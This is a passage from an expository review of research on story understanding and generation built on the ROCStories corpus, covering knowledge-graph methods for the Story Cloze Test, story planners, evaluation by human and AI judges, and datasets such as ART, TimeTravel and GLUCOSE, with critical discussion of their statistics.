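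The 91.9% may also be slightly too high. It is the best of five results on the test set, and the paper doesn't mention using separate stories to choose the number of passes. The five results average 91.2%, and chance differences in training could produce about as much spread as they show. Using the average would make the gain over BERT two points.

COMET's inferences are often poor in the context of a story, which is another reason to doubt that they explain the gain. Gabriel, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021), in *Paragraph-level Commonsense Transformers with Recurrent Memory*, point out that COMET processes one sentence at a time. In a story that begins with a high water bill, Ella walks around her property. COMET may infer that she wants to admire the view, but she is more likely looking for a leak. Gabriel and colleagues collected inferences of this kind for ROCStories, filtered them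 for fit with the story and asked people to judge a sample. The judges, who were fairly strict, found only 34% relevant. Tian and colleagues' network may have learned to ignore the bad inferences, or gained mostly from other parts of the graph.

The method also helped on a second benchmark, CosmosQA, where it raised the ALBERT model's accuracy from 82.3% to 84.5%. This makes it less likely that the improvement on the Story Cloze Test was due to chance, but it doesn't separate the effect of the knowledge from the effect of the structure either.

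### The share due to the language model

The scores for GPT and BERT allow a rough comparison between adding knowledge and changing the language model:

| Language model | Alone | With ConceptNet vectors and mood | With the ATOMIC graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 86.5% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| BERT | 89.2% | not tested | 91.9% |

Adding the graph raises accuracy by 1.8 points with GPT and 2.7 with BERT. Replacing GPT with BERT raises it by 2.7 points without the graph and 3.6 with it. The largest gain came earlier, when plain GPT scored 8.9 points higher than Chaturvedi and colleagues' model, which used carefully designed features.

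If the scores were independent, the difference between two of them would have a standard error of about one point. The graph's gain with BERT is clearly larger than that. Its gain with GPT is borderline, and so is its 0.7-point lead over the ConceptNet system, which Tian and colleagues cite as evidence that knowledge about events is more useful. Those two systems also use different networks, as well as different knowledge.

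These experiments measure how much a knowledge graph adds to what a model has already learned, not how much common sense the questions require. BERT answers 89.2% of the questions correctly without a graph, so even a clear gain from adding one wouldn't show that the test needs it. The test may still require common sense if the gain is small, because BERT may have already learned the relevant parts of ATOMIC from its training text, such as that people who yell are usually angry.

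A better experiment would give each story the inferences that COMET generated for a different story and keep everything else the same. If accuracy stayed near 91.9%, the extra network would explain the gain. If it fell to about 90%, the content of the inferences would matter. Repeating the comparison on version 1.5 would also help, since neither Chen and colleagues nor Tian and colleagues report results for it.

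### Is explicit structure worth having?

The main argument for explicit structure is that people can inspect and correct it. The weights in Agatha's story show that GPT determined the choice of ending and that the word similarities favoured the wrong one. Someone reading Tian and colleagues' graph for Ella's story could delete the inference about the view, add one about a leak and run the model again. There is no similarly simple way to correct a single inference in GPT.

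This advantage is limited when the answer comes mostly from a pretrained model. The gate's weights don't explain why GPT scored one ending higher, and a sensible graph doesn't prove that the final score depended on it. To find out, researchers would have to change individual inferences and see whether the answer changed.

The argument against these additions is that later models did as well without them. Google's FLAN scored 92.1% in 2021 with no knowledge graph and no training on the Story Cloze Test. FLAN was also a much larger model, so its score doesn't show that a graph would not have helped it. But using a graph also adds sources of error. Tian and colleagues' system needs COMET as well as software to parse sentences and match names to pronouns, and mistakes made by each carry over to the next step.

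Explicit structure is more clearly useful when a question depends on exact details. In *CORRPUS*, Dong, Martin and Callison-Burch (2022) used Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code, to keep a record of a story in Python. The record lists each character's location and possessions, and Codex updates it sentence by sentence. If Mary picks up a football in the bathroom and then goes to the garden, a function called "go" changes her location and that of everything she is carrying, so the record puts the football in the garden.

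Codex was given three kinds of prompt, each with one solved example. In the simplest, the story's sentences appear as comments in the code, and Codex fills in the changes. In another, it writes a separate function for each sentence. In the third, it receives general functions such as "go" and only has to choose the right one and fill in the details. One test is about where objects are, and guessing scores 25%. The other is about whether a story contradicts its premise. Its score is the chance that the system rates a contradictory pair as more suspicious than a consistent one, so guessing scores 0.5.

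| Method | Locating objects | Finding contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, ordinary prompt | 56.5% | 0.52 |
| Codex, ordinary prompt | 57.8% | not tested |
| Codex, comments | 67.0% | 0.75 |
| Codex, one function per sentence | 78.7% | 0.79 |
| Codex, general functions | 99.1% | 0.70 |

With an ordinary prompt, Codex did hardly better than GPT-3, so the improvement in locating objects came from the record, not the change of model. The researchers also contributed much of the improvement by writing the rule that objects move with the person carrying them. The general functions did worst of the three on contradictions, which mostly concern facts such as eye colour or occupation. That test has only 200 pairs of premise and story, so some of the differences between prompts could be due to chance.

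Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to know in advance what to track. They didn't try the method on the Story Cloze Test, where this would be difficult. A record of locations would help with Gina's lost phone, but the story about Johnny and Anita would need a record of what each believes and wants. Another story might depend on money or the weather.

More recent language models can sometimes produce a useful structure themselves, such as the diagrams of causes that helped them with stories told in reverse order. Researchers could check the models' answers about those stories against known causes, which ROCStories doesn't provide.

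## Planning a story and writing its ending

In the Story Cloze Test, a model only has to choose an ending, because a crowd worker has already written the right one. Under the fifth premise, success at choosing should carry over to harder tasks, such as writing. Researchers have used ROCStories to train and test programs that write whole stories, and several of these programs plan the story first.

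### A keyword for each sentence

The system that Yao, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Plan-and-Write*, describe starts from nothing but a title. It produces a storyline of five words, one per sentence, and then writes the sentences. ROCStories has titles but no storylines, so the researchers used software to pick out the most important word in each sentence. For a story called "The Bike Accident", this gave:

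Carrie → bike → sneak → nervous → leg

In the story, Carrie can ride a bike but doesn't have one, so she sneaks rides on her sister's. She gets nervous on a hill, crashes into a wall and gashes her leg.

Yao and colleagues compared two ways of planning:

- **Static planning:** One network writes the whole storyline, basing each word on the title and the earlier words. A second network then writes the story from the title and the finished storyline.
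- **Dynamic planning:** The system alternates. It picks the next keyword from the title, the sentences so far and the previous keyword, writes one sentence around it, and then picks another.

With a static plan, the network has the word "leg" in its input while it writes the first sentence, so that sentence can set up the accident. A dynamic plan can adapt to what the network has just written, but it contains nothing about what comes later.

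A plan also makes repetition easier to prevent. Yao and colleagues did so by banning repeated words in the storyline. For the title "Computer", a network without a plan wrote that a man bought a new computer, went to the store, bought a new computer, bought the computer and installed it. The static planner produced the storyline "computer → slow → work → day → buy", and the resulting story was about someone who buys a new computer because the old one is slow and stops working.

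For 300 titles, Mechanical Turk workers read pairs of stories and chose the better one, with five judgments per pair. The percentages don't add up to 100, presumably because the rest were ties.

| Comparison | More coherent | More interesting | Better overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic plan v. no plan | 37.2% v. 28.6% | 43.5% v. 26.7% | 42.9% v. 27.0% |
| Static plan v. no plan | 39.4% v. 32.3% | 39.5% v. 35.7% | 40.9% v. 34.2% |
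| Static plan v. dynamic plan | 49.5% v. 28.3% | 42.6% v. 34.4% | 50.1% v. 30.1% |

The 20-point overall lead of static over dynamic planning is far too large to be chance. Static planning's 3.8-point lead over no planning on interest is less certain. Even if all 1,500 judgments were independent, that gap would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. Yao and colleagues nevertheless describe the planners as significantly better on every aspect.

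The two planners also used different kinds of network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning ahead. A later system, *MEGATRON-CNTRL* (2020), got the opposite result with a language model of 124 million parameters. By an automatic measure, 20.0% of its output was repetitive with dynamic planning and 23.9% with static planning. But the system also retrieved common-sense facts to guide each sentence. Without them, the figures were 23.6% and 24.0%, so the timing of the plan made little difference. Nobody rated the stories in this comparison, and less repetition doesn't mean that a story makes sense.

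A keyword plan does little to keep events consistent. In one of the static planner's stories, Joe needs glasses and goes to the store. He has no money, but he finds a pair he likes and buys them. The list "glasses → store → money → pair → bought" would fit this story, but it doesn't record that Joe can't pay.

### Choosing from 100,000 sentences

In *Toward Better Storylines with Sentence-Level Language Models*, Ippolito, Eck and colleagues (2020) had a model choose the next sentence of a story from a large pool of human-written sentences, so it didn't have to write fluent prose itself. This task is somewhere between the Story Cloze Test and writing an ending.

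BERT first turns each of the four context sentences into a vector of 768 numbers. A small network reads all four vectors and produces one new vector, h, which is its prediction of what the fifth sentence's vector will be. If candidate i has the vector eᵢ, its probability is

P(i) = exp(eᵢ · h) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ · h)

The sum runs over all the candidates. During training, these are the true fifth sentence and about 96,000 endings from other ROCStories.

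At first the network often gave high scores to sentences from the context. Ippolito and colleagues therefore added a second training task, in which it had to score the true ending higher than the story's first four sentences. This raised its accuracy on the Story Cloze Test from 68.8% to 73.0%. It scored almost the same on version 1.5, at 72.1%, whereas Sharma and colleagues' ending-only classifier lost seven points between the two versions. Ippolito and colleagues' network had never trained on wrong endings written by crowd workers, so it couldn't have learned those workers' habits, and its steady score suggests that it didn't depend on them.

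The network then ranked nearly 100,000 fifth sentences for each story. The second training task hurt performance in this test. The share of stories with the true ending in the top ten fell from 6.2% to 3.4%, and from 10.3% to 6.2% for a better variant of the network. A network trained against only one random alternative at a time still scored over 70% on the Story Cloze Test, but training against many alternatives was necessary to do well at ranking.

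The likely reason is that the two tests require different skills. Both endings of a Story Cloze item are about the same people and topic, so a model benefits from learning that resembling the context isn't enough. In the large pool, most sentences are about something else, so resemblance to the context is a useful clue.

Ranking is also much more demanding. A model that prefers the true ending to 99% of the other sentences will be right 99% of the time against one random alternative, but in a pool of 100,000, about 1,000 sentences will still score higher than the true ending.

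Some of those 1,000 may be good endings. In one story, a family takes a boat out and sees dolphins. The true ending, in which they play with the dolphins and return to the dock, ranked ninth. One higher-ranked sentence said they were lucky to see the dolphins and it made the trip more fun, which is just as good. Other cases were real mistakes. In one, Becky is cold and wraps herself up. The true ending, in which she finally gets warm, ranked 3,028th, while the top choice was about somebody called Laura who was still shivering.

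### Working backwards from the ending

*Inferring the Reader* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) points out that a language model can write likely words from left to right without making one event lead logically to the next, while readers judge coherence by following causes and goals. Their system checks each new sentence with COMET, a model trained on ATOMIC's causes and effects. If one character gives another a burger, COMET infers that the second may want to say thanks, so the system keeps a next sentence in which they do. It rejects candidates whose inferred motives and effects don't match the previous sentence well enough. In their experiments, people found the stories more coherent than those of earlier systems. But the check only connects neighbouring sentences, so it can't steer a story towards a particular ending.

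*Automated Storytelling via Causal, Commonsense Plot Ordering* (Ammanabrolu, Cheung and colleagues, 2021) starts with two fixed events and generates the events between them. Its program uses COMET to work forwards from what a character wants after the first event and backwards from what the character needs before the second, then joins the two chains. In one example, Sherlock Holmes notices the knees of a pair of trousers and must end up outside Wilson's shop. He therefore wants to clean up, takes a shower, gets ready and walks to the store. Each step follows plausibly from the last, but nothing in the chain connects the trousers to the shop.

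The planner that Ye, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Story Planning*, built starts from the ending alone. It adapts an older kind of planning program, which could guarantee that every event had what it needed but relied on people to write out all the possible actions by hand. Ye and colleagues instead get this information from GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters:

1. Take an event whose requirements the plan hasn't met, starting with the ending.
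2. Ask GPT-J what the event requires. Separate prompts cover the objects a character needs, the character's location, the state of an object, how the event became possible, earlier dealings between the characters, and the reason for the event.
3. For each requirement, check whether the user has declared it true at the start or an event already in the plan meets it. If not, ask GPT-J for an event that would.
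4. Repeat this for the new events until no requirements are left, then put the events in an order that respects all the links.

Here is part of the plan for the ending "Sally shot John":

| Event | What it requires | Earlier event that provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Sally shoots John | Sally has a gun | Sally buys a gun from the store |
| | The gun is loaded | Sally loads the gun |
| | The two have quarrelled | Sally argues with John at her house |
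| Sally buys a gun | Sally is at the store | Sally walks to the store |
| Sally argues with John | John is at Sally's house | John drives to Sally's house |

The full plan has eight events, and a reader can look up why nearly all of them are there. But Sally walks to the store and drives home, and no event explains where the car came from. The planner also doesn't check whether one event undoes another, so it wouldn't detect the problem if Sally gave the gun away before the argument.

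### Testing what made an event possible

Ye and colleagues tested the plots by asking GPT-3 which earlier event, if any, had made each event possible. A plot's score was the share of these questions for which GPT-3 found an answer in the story. They used titles from 50 ROCStories and removed sentences that didn't describe events.

| Source of the plot | Questions with an answer |
|---|---|
| Neural Story Planning | 85.7% |
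| ROCStories, written by people | 85.4% |
| A model trained on ROCStories and two common-sense databases | 76.7% |
| Ammanabrolu and colleagues' system | 75.1% |
| GPT-J writing the story directly | 71.4% |
| A later version of Plan-and-Write | 67.7% |

The comparison with GPT-J is the most useful, because both plots come from the same language model. The backward search raised the score by 14 points, or about three standard errors at roughly 150 questions per system. The later version of Plan-and-Write came last, which fits the story about Joe's glasses, since keywords determine a story's topics but not the causes of its events.

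The planner's tie with human writers means much less, because people leave out what readers can infer, while the planner spells it out, which makes the questions easier to answer. Ye and colleagues warn against concluding that their planner does better than people. GPT-3 also makes mistakes as a judge. When the researchers replaced an event with one from an unrelated story, GPT-3 correctly answered "none" only 71% of the time, so a random event would still get credit 29% of the time.

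The measure doesn't capture almost anything else that makes a story good. One complete plot by Ye and colleagues' planner has only three events: John walks to a shop, buys food and manages to drink two more glasses of water there. John has to be at the shop to buy food there, but buying food doesn't explain the water, and the plot would make a dull story.

With a planner, a system can commit to an ending early and record the purpose of each event. Left-to-right models can also learn to prepare for an ending, but their output contains no explicit record of what they are preparing for.

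Planning still seems to help newer models with longer texts. *STORYTELLER* (2025) describes a system that sets its plot points before writing, and people preferred its stories to those that models wrote directly. Its prompts came from a collection whose stories average 735 words, compared with about 50 in ROCStories. A writer is much less likely to lose track of the plot in five sentences, so planning should matter less there.

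### Many good endings, one reference

The usual automatic measures compare a model's text with one that a person wrote. BLEU, which researchers designed for translation, counts how many of the model's words and short word sequences also appear in the human reference. This works badly for endings. Suppose the reference ending to the story about the lost phone is "Gina found her phone in the car", and two models write:

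- "Gina never found her phone in the car."
- "It had slipped under the back seat."

The first ending contradicts the reference, but seven of its eight words match. The second is a good ending but shares only "the" with the reference. Counting longer sequences doesn't help, since five of the first ending's seven word pairs match and none of the second's do. Yao et al. and Ye et al. both rejected BLEU as a measure of their stories for similar reasons.

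*Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) shows that word overlap and judged quality can diverge in practice. In the study, models rewrote the endings of 1,871 stories after an event in each had changed. Models trained on human endings came closest to the human references in wording. The judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, rated the human endings highest, followed by those from models trained on another AI model's scores, even though these models' wording was the least like the references. The result doesn't settle which models wrote better, because training a model to score well with one AI judge may also teach it to score well with others.

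Another option is to measure a single property of the text. Cavazza (2025), in *Large Language Models Preserve Semantic Isotopies in Story Continuations*, studied whether models keep to a story's theme. Five models with 3 to 27 billion parameters each continued 10,000 ROCStories by about 100 words. GPT-4o then named the main theme of each completed text and listed the words that expressed it. The theme of injury, for example, might include "cut", "hospital", "doctor" and "stitching". For each text, Cavazza calculated

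balance = share of the continuation that the theme spans / share of the original that it spans

The average was close to 1 for all five models, so the themes continued about as evenly as they had begun. Cavazza excluded nearly 6% of the texts from the averages as outliers. GPT-4o also made mistakes identifying themes, correctly naming 69.4% of a set of 36 that scholars had identified in published work.

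Keeping to the theme is a low standard for an ending. In the story where an SUV destroys Stacey's car, even the wrong ending, in which she drives that car to work, keeps to the theme of cars. The smallest model also did about as well as the largest, which suggests the standard is low, since larger models are usually much better at choosing endings. In the example Cavazza prints, the model continues a story that had already ended, so it didn't have to resolve anything.

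### Human and model judges

Researchers who want an overall verdict on a story usually ask people. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) lists several ways to do this. Readers can compare two stories, rate one on a scale or rank several endings, and in one study ten creative writers applied 14 yes-or-no tests to 48 stories. None of these methods removes differences in taste. Yao and colleagues' judges agreed only moderately, at 0.30 to 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

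Language models are cheaper than human judges, but they rate stories differently. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,133 sets of four stories, each with one that people had confirmed as the best. GPT-4o was the most accurate of the existing models they tested, picking that story 66.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Several reward models, which developers train to score text as people would, did worse than guessing, and the lowest picked the best story 14.9% of the time. A result that far below chance suggests that the model consistently gives higher scores to qualities that readers don't favour. Xia and colleagues also found that existing reward models tend to score stories by language models above stories by people. Training a story-writing model on such scores would push it further towards that style.

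Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2026), in *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models*, had Llama-3.1-8B write endings of up to 22 words for ROCStories and used GPT-4o to compare each with a human ending. Llama's ending won or tied in 87.2% of comparisons.

That sounds as if a small model writes better endings than people do, but the figure counts ties as successes. If the judge declares a tie in a share t of cases and the two writers are otherwise equally good, each will win or tie

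t + (1 − t) / 2

of the time. With ties in 74% of cases, this gives 87%, so the result is compatible with no difference at all. Without the number of ties, we can't tell.

The comparison may also favour the model in other ways. ROCStories writers had to stay within 70 characters, and their endings average 11 words, half the model's limit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AI judges tend to rate longer answers higher. For their main task they told GPT-4o to prefer concise answers, but for ROCStories they told it only to consider the length limit, along with five other criteria that include a "fresh and interesting perspective". The original writers, by contrast, were aiming for a realistic story without irrelevant details. In a check on 50 examples, people agreed with GPT-4o 81.6% of the time. That is encouraging, but the figure is uncertain by about 11 points either way.

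### Stories as planning problems

Taste matters less if a story has to satisfy explicit rules. Wang and Kreminski (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate Good Stories?*, gave models a small story world, a list of permitted actions and a final situation to reach. A logic program then checked the sequence of actions that each model proposed. There were three worlds:

- **Secret agent:** The agent has to collect what he needs, get past the guards and kill a mastermind. Every action must be possible when it happens.
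- **Aladdin:** A king must marry Jasmine and the spirit of a magic lamp must die. Every deliberate action must also serve a goal that an earlier event gave to the character.
- **Western:** A child needs medicine for a snakebite, and a parent tries to steal it. The plan must include a conflict, in which one character's action would spoil another's plan.

These are the numbers of successes in 30 attempts, with a single prompt and no feedback:

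| Model | Secret agent | Aladdin | Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| o1 | 30 | 14 | 20 |

Only the last two models, which had been trained to reason at length before answering, solved the Aladdin problem. All four models are now old, and current ones would probably do much better. The more lasting finding is that motives and conflict were harder for the models than physical causes. Solution length can't fully explain this, since the shortest solution takes six steps for the Western and seven for the secret agent story.

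The models' typical mistake on Aladdin's story was to assume motives. In one plan by o1, Aladdin kills the dragon because it threatens him, but then takes its lamp although nothing has given him a reason to want it. Wang and Kreminski suggest that models learn this from fiction, which often leaves motives unstated. Many readers would accept the plan because they would supply a motive themselves. The logic program can also be too lenient. It accepted a plan in which the parent takes medicine from the sick child to heal the child, because this technically creates a conflict over who has the medicine.

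So the rules catch gaps that a casual reader would miss, but they don't define a good story. They are most useful as feedback during writing. GPT-4o's successes on the secret agent story rose from 13 to 29 when the program reported the result of each action before the model chose the next.

### How far choosing and writing come apart

Two studies suggest that choosing and writing are different skills. Ippolito and colleagues found a change that improved performance on one task but not on a harder one, although the harder task was still a kind of choosing. Zhang and colleagues also tested writing. After they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on CommonGen, a set of short sentences that people had written around given words, its average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of common sense fell only from 63.8% to 60.1%, but the share of its ROCStories endings that won or tied fell from 87.2% to 43.0%.

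In one of these stories, Harriet reads a mystery all evening and quietly closes the book. The fine-tuned model ended it by describing the picture on the cover, a lone figure in a forest with a cabin to the right. It had apparently learned to write captions. This doesn't suggest that it had forgotten what people do after finishing a book, and a multiple-choice test might not have revealed any problem. The average accuracy hides some large changes, a 17-point fall on one of the three tests and a 9-point rise on another, and the Story Cloze Test was not one of the three. But it still shows that a model can keep much of its ability to choose the right answer while its writing gets far worse.

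Writing endings and choosing them aren't completely separate, because a model can write several endings and use a good chooser to pick one. Suppose a model writes a good ending 30% of the time. If it writes ten independently, the chance that at least one is good is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, and the chooser then has to find it. Xia and colleagues tried this with a reward model trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories, and its picks generally matched human preferences better than those of other reward models.

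A high Story Cloze score is some evidence that a model could help to write good endings by choosing among drafts, but weak evidence that it would write them unaided. Choosing among drafts would also be harder than the test, because a model's drafts are likely to be fluent, on topic and similar in mood, whereas many of the test's wrong endings can be identified without reading the story.

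## Asking for causes, missing events and changed endings

Someone who can pick the right ending to a story can usually also explain why its events happened, guess what it left out, and work out how it would have gone if an early event had been different. The fifth premise is that the same is true of models. Several teams have tested these abilities directly, mostly with material from ROCStories.

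### What happened in between

In *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning*, Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) took the first and last sentences of ROCStories and asked what could have happened between them. This requires abductive reasoning, which means inferring the most plausible explanation from incomplete observations. Their dataset, ART, has about 20,000 such pairs of sentences. In its multiple-choice task, a system is given both sentences and chooses between two explanations. In one of the paper's examples, Carl goes to a store desperate for flour tortillas for a recipe, and he leaves very frustrated. The two possible explanations are that the cashier was rude and that the store had corn tortillas but no flour ones.

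The tortillas are the better explanation, but only for someone who keeps Carl's errand in mind. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an explanation h, given the first sentence O₁ and the last sentence O₂, is proportional to

P(h | O₁) × P(O₂ | h, O₁)

A simpler model leaves O₁ out of the second factor, so its estimate of how likely Carl is to be frustrated doesn't depend on what he wanted. Suppose the two explanations are equally likely before we learn his mood, and a rude cashier frustrates 60% of shoppers. Suppose a lack of flour tortillas frustrates 5% of shoppers in general but 90% of those who came for them. The odds are then 12 to 1 in favor of the cashier under the simpler model, and 3 to 2 in favor of the tortillas under the full model.

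This makes ART a better test of whether a model follows events than the Story Cloze Test, where a BERT-based system performed almost as well when Cui and colleagues deleted any one of the first three sentences. ART also keeps items of a kind that the Story Cloze filter removed. When workers examined 1,000 of the wrong explanations, they found that 22% made a coherent story that was less likely than the right one. These items test whether a model knows what tends to happen, as well as what makes an acceptable story.

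Workers wrote the right explanations, and other workers made wrong ones by changing up to five words. BERT could choose correctly 88% of the time at this stage. Bhagavatula and colleagues then used adversarial filtering, with BERT as the classifier, to keep the pair of explanations that was hardest to separate. They also made a version filtered with OpenAI's first GPT. These are the accuracies of fine-tuned BERT on both:

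| What BERT received with the explanations | ART | Version filtered with GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.5% | 55.9% |
| First sentence | 63.5% | 63.9% |
| Last sentence | 66.6% | 68.1% |
| Both, considered separately | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| Both, considered together | 68.6% | 72.0% |

The explanations alone give far fewer clues to the right answer than the endings of the Story Cloze Test, which were enough for Cui and colleagues' system to score 80.6%. BERT's low score isn't just a result of testing it on data it had helped filter, since it did even worse on the version that GPT had filtered.

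In the GPT version, considering both sentences together raised the score by almost seven points, as expected from Carl's story. In the final version, this advantage disappeared. The filter had used the BERT model that combined the two sentences, so it probably removed many of the items where combining them helped. That made the test harder for BERT but less useful for testing whether BERT could reason this way.

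People scored 91.4% on ART, but this is the accuracy of a majority vote among three workers. If each worker is right with probability q and they make mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

3q² − 2q³

A q of 0.82 is enough to give 91.4%, so one person working alone might score as low as 82%. A model that scored 85% could then be below the published human figure but better than a typical person. The 91.4% figure is still more informative than the Story Cloze Test's 100%.

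ART also has a writing task, in which systems write their own explanations. Judges accepted 96% of the explanations that people wrote, compared with 42% for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and 45% when the model also received inferences from COMET. BERT scored 69% on the multiple-choice task, which falls to 38% after correcting for lucky guesses. These results therefore don't show that writing an explanation was harder for models than choosing one.

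The scores are from 2019, and current models would almost certainly do much better. As with everything built on ROCStories, a model that had memorised the corpus could also do well on ART by recalling the real middle of each story instead of inferring what happened.

### Changing one event

In *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation*, Qin, Bosselut and colleagues (2019) asked how a story would have gone if its second sentence had been different. In one example, Pierre loves Halloween and decides to be a vampire, so he gets a black cape and white face paint. In the changed second sentence, he decides to be a werewolf instead, and the system has to rewrite the last three sentences while changing as little as possible. The cape might become a brown sweater, but Pierre's love of Halloween should stay.

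The task tests causal reasoning because it requires small changes. A model may write a coherent new story about a werewolf without identifying which of the original events depended on the vampire. To keep the right parts of the original, it has to distinguish the events the change affects from those it doesn't.

The TimeTravel dataset has 29,849 rewritten endings. One group of workers changed a story's second sentence so that at least one later sentence no longer fit, and another group repaired the ending. The second sentence therefore matters in every properly made item, which is not true of the Story Cloze Test. TimeTravel also has no pairs of candidate endings that a model could compare without reading the story.

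Mechanical Turk workers rated 100 rewritten endings from each source from 1 to 3. The models here are medium-sized versions of GPT-2.

| Source of the ending | Fits the first sentence | Keeps the original plot | Respects the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without further training | 2.44 | 1.62 | 2.05 |
| GPT-2 trained on ROCStories | 2.58 | 1.79 | 2.07 |
| GPT-2 trained on people's rewritten endings | 2.75 | 2.62 | 1.82 |
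| People | 2.83 | 2.55 | 2.52 |

Training GPT-2 on the task made it worse at the most important part, because it learned to copy the original ending. In one original story, Rob trips over another player during a soccer game, apologises and goes on to play the best game of his life. When the story was changed so that Rob took up the guitar, the trained model wrote that he tripped over the guitar during the song, apologised, and played the best song of his life. It kept so close to the original plot that it scored higher than people did for preserving the plot.

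Scoring endings by their word overlap with human endings gives high scores to the same mistake. These scores correlated at 0.68 with ratings for keeping the plot, but at −0.18 with ratings for respecting the change.

Copying works partly because of how people wrote the data. In another item, Alec buys lettered blocks for his daughter, who makes words with them, and he is happy to see her verbal ability develop. In the changed version, Alec can't afford blocks, so he makes some himself, and the last sentence stays the same. Workers who must change as little as possible tend to steer the story back to its original conclusion, usually a happy one, so a model that copies the last sentence gets it right.

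### Retelling in 2026

Researchers still use TimeTravel. *DTO* (2026) tests a training method on both TimeTravel and ART. *Back to the Future* (2020) had used the same two datasets to test a method that needed no labelled examples. *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, the 2026 study of rewritten endings, offers a direct comparison with people. Gemini 3 Flash rated each retelling from 1 to 3 on whether it avoided contradictions, connected its events and was as complete as the original. The overall score was the lowest of the three ratings, because one serious flaw can ruin a short story.

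The researchers trained three models in two ways. In the first, the model imitated people's rewritten endings. In the second, it wrote 16 versions of each retelling, and a separate AI judge rewarded those with more of the stages described by the literary theorist Tzvetan Todorov. In his account, a stable situation is disrupted, someone recognises the problem and tries to repair it, and a new stable situation follows.

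| Model | No training on the task | Imitating people | Rewarded for story stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.08 | 2.26 | 2.55 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 1.94 | 2.32 | 2.52 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 2.22 | 2.21 | 2.43 |

People's endings scored 2.81. The rewards closed about two-thirds of the gap for Llama and Qwen and about a third for Olmo.

The imitating models matched people on completeness, scoring 2.91 to 2.93 against people's 2.93, but they still copied the original endings. In one item, Kimmy is on a school trip to Paris, and in the changed sentence her plane crashes and kills everyone on board. The imitating Llama kept the original ending, in which the students can't wait to see the museums and Kimmy is very excited. A much larger model trained in the same way as Qin and colleagues' model made the same mistake seven years after their experiment.

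The overall gap between models and people is less certain than it looks from the scores, because readers disagree about what is logical even in stories this short. In one retelling, Evan goes to buy a bicycle but forgets his money, then looks around for something else he can afford. Two annotators gave this the top rating for logic. A third gave it the lowest, since someone without money can't afford anything. On 200 stories, Gemini's ratings agreed moderately with the annotators', about as well as the annotators' agreed with one another. A fourth reader preferred the Llama trained with rewards to the one trained by imitation 72% of the time, but compared only 50 stories, and all four readers were among the paper's authors.

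### Naming the cause

Rewriting a story tests knowledge of causes indirectly. Mostafazadeh, Kalyanpur and colleagues (2020), in *GLUCOSE*, asked for the causes themselves. In one of their stories, Gage is riding his bike when a car turns in front of him. He turns sharply, falls off and skins his knee. For each chosen sentence, workers filled in up to ten kinds of cause and effect. For Gage's sharp turn, their answers included:

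- **Event that caused it:** a car turned in front of him
- **Motive:** he wanted safety
- **Location that made it possible:** he was close to a car
- **Possession that made it possible:** he had a bike
- **Resulting change of location:** he was further from the car

Workers also turned each answer into a general rule, for instance that someone who wants safety moves away from something dangerous. Because these rules have to hold outside the story, they separate knowledge about the world from knowledge of how stories go, which the Story Cloze Test does not do.

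GLUCOSE has about 335,000 pairs of specific statements and general rules, drawn from 4,881 ROCStories simple enough for young children. Judges rated answers from 0 to 3. GPT-2 without further training averaged between 0.6 and 1.2, depending on the kind of cause or effect. Li, Martin and Callison-Burch (2022) report in *CIS2* that a fine-tuned T5 averaged 2.5 and people averaged 2.8.

T5's impressive score may partly reflect the choice of test items. An answer entered the test only if three workers had phrased it in very similar words. People are most likely to agree on wording when they repeat a sentence from the story, so the test probably contains fewer unstated causes than the full dataset, where they are common. In a sample of answers about the events before and after a sentence, about two-thirds of the time at least one worker added something that wasn't in the story.

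Li and colleagues had a different objection. Half of every GLUCOSE answer restates the sentence that the model has to explain, so a model can earn much of its score by copying. They trained T5 on incomplete versions of the task and measured the overlap with people's answers using BLEU:

| What T5 received | BLEU, specific statements |
|---|---|
| Whole story, with the chosen sentence marked | 70.7 |
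| Everything up to and including the chosen sentence | 68.3 |
| Everything except the chosen sentence | 41.6 |
| Only the sentences before it | 35.9 |

In the last version, the model got half the full score without receiving the event it was supposed to explain. In the second version, removing everything after the chosen sentence lowered the average score by just 2.4 points, even though the cause can come later in the story. In one story, the narrator can't find some tools, and only the final sentence reveals that someone stole them the night before.

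In their simplified task, CIS², the model writes no text and only gives the number of the story sentence that caused, or resulted from, the chosen one. For the missing tools, it should pick the last sentence. A T5 model trained on the original task picked the right sentence 61.9% of the time, compared with 66.2% for one trained on CIS². Guessing among the four other sentences would score 25%.

The improvement may depend on how Li and colleagues made the labels. They had a program, rather than people, pick the cause by finding the story sentence most similar to the GLUCOSE answer. When they measured similarity with a language model, the CIS² version scored 4.3 points higher. When they used shared words instead, it scored 8.8 points lower. They planned to have workers check the labels, which would also have given a better estimate of how well people do the task.

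Random guessing may also be too low a baseline. ROCStories usually presents events in order, so a program could often find a cause by picking the previous sentence and an effect by picking the next. It would be useful to know how often this rule works, because a score of 66% is less impressive if the rule gets half the items right.

CIS² also loses part of what made GLUCOSE interesting, because when the real cause isn't in the story, the program still labels the nearest sentence as the answer. Gage's wish for safety can't be a correct answer in this format, although it is the kind of fact that people leave unsaid. Li and colleagues also mention TellMeWhy, a dataset of 30,000 questions about why characters in ROCStories act as they do. Models did far worse than people on it, especially when the answer lay outside the story.

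### Restoring missing sentences

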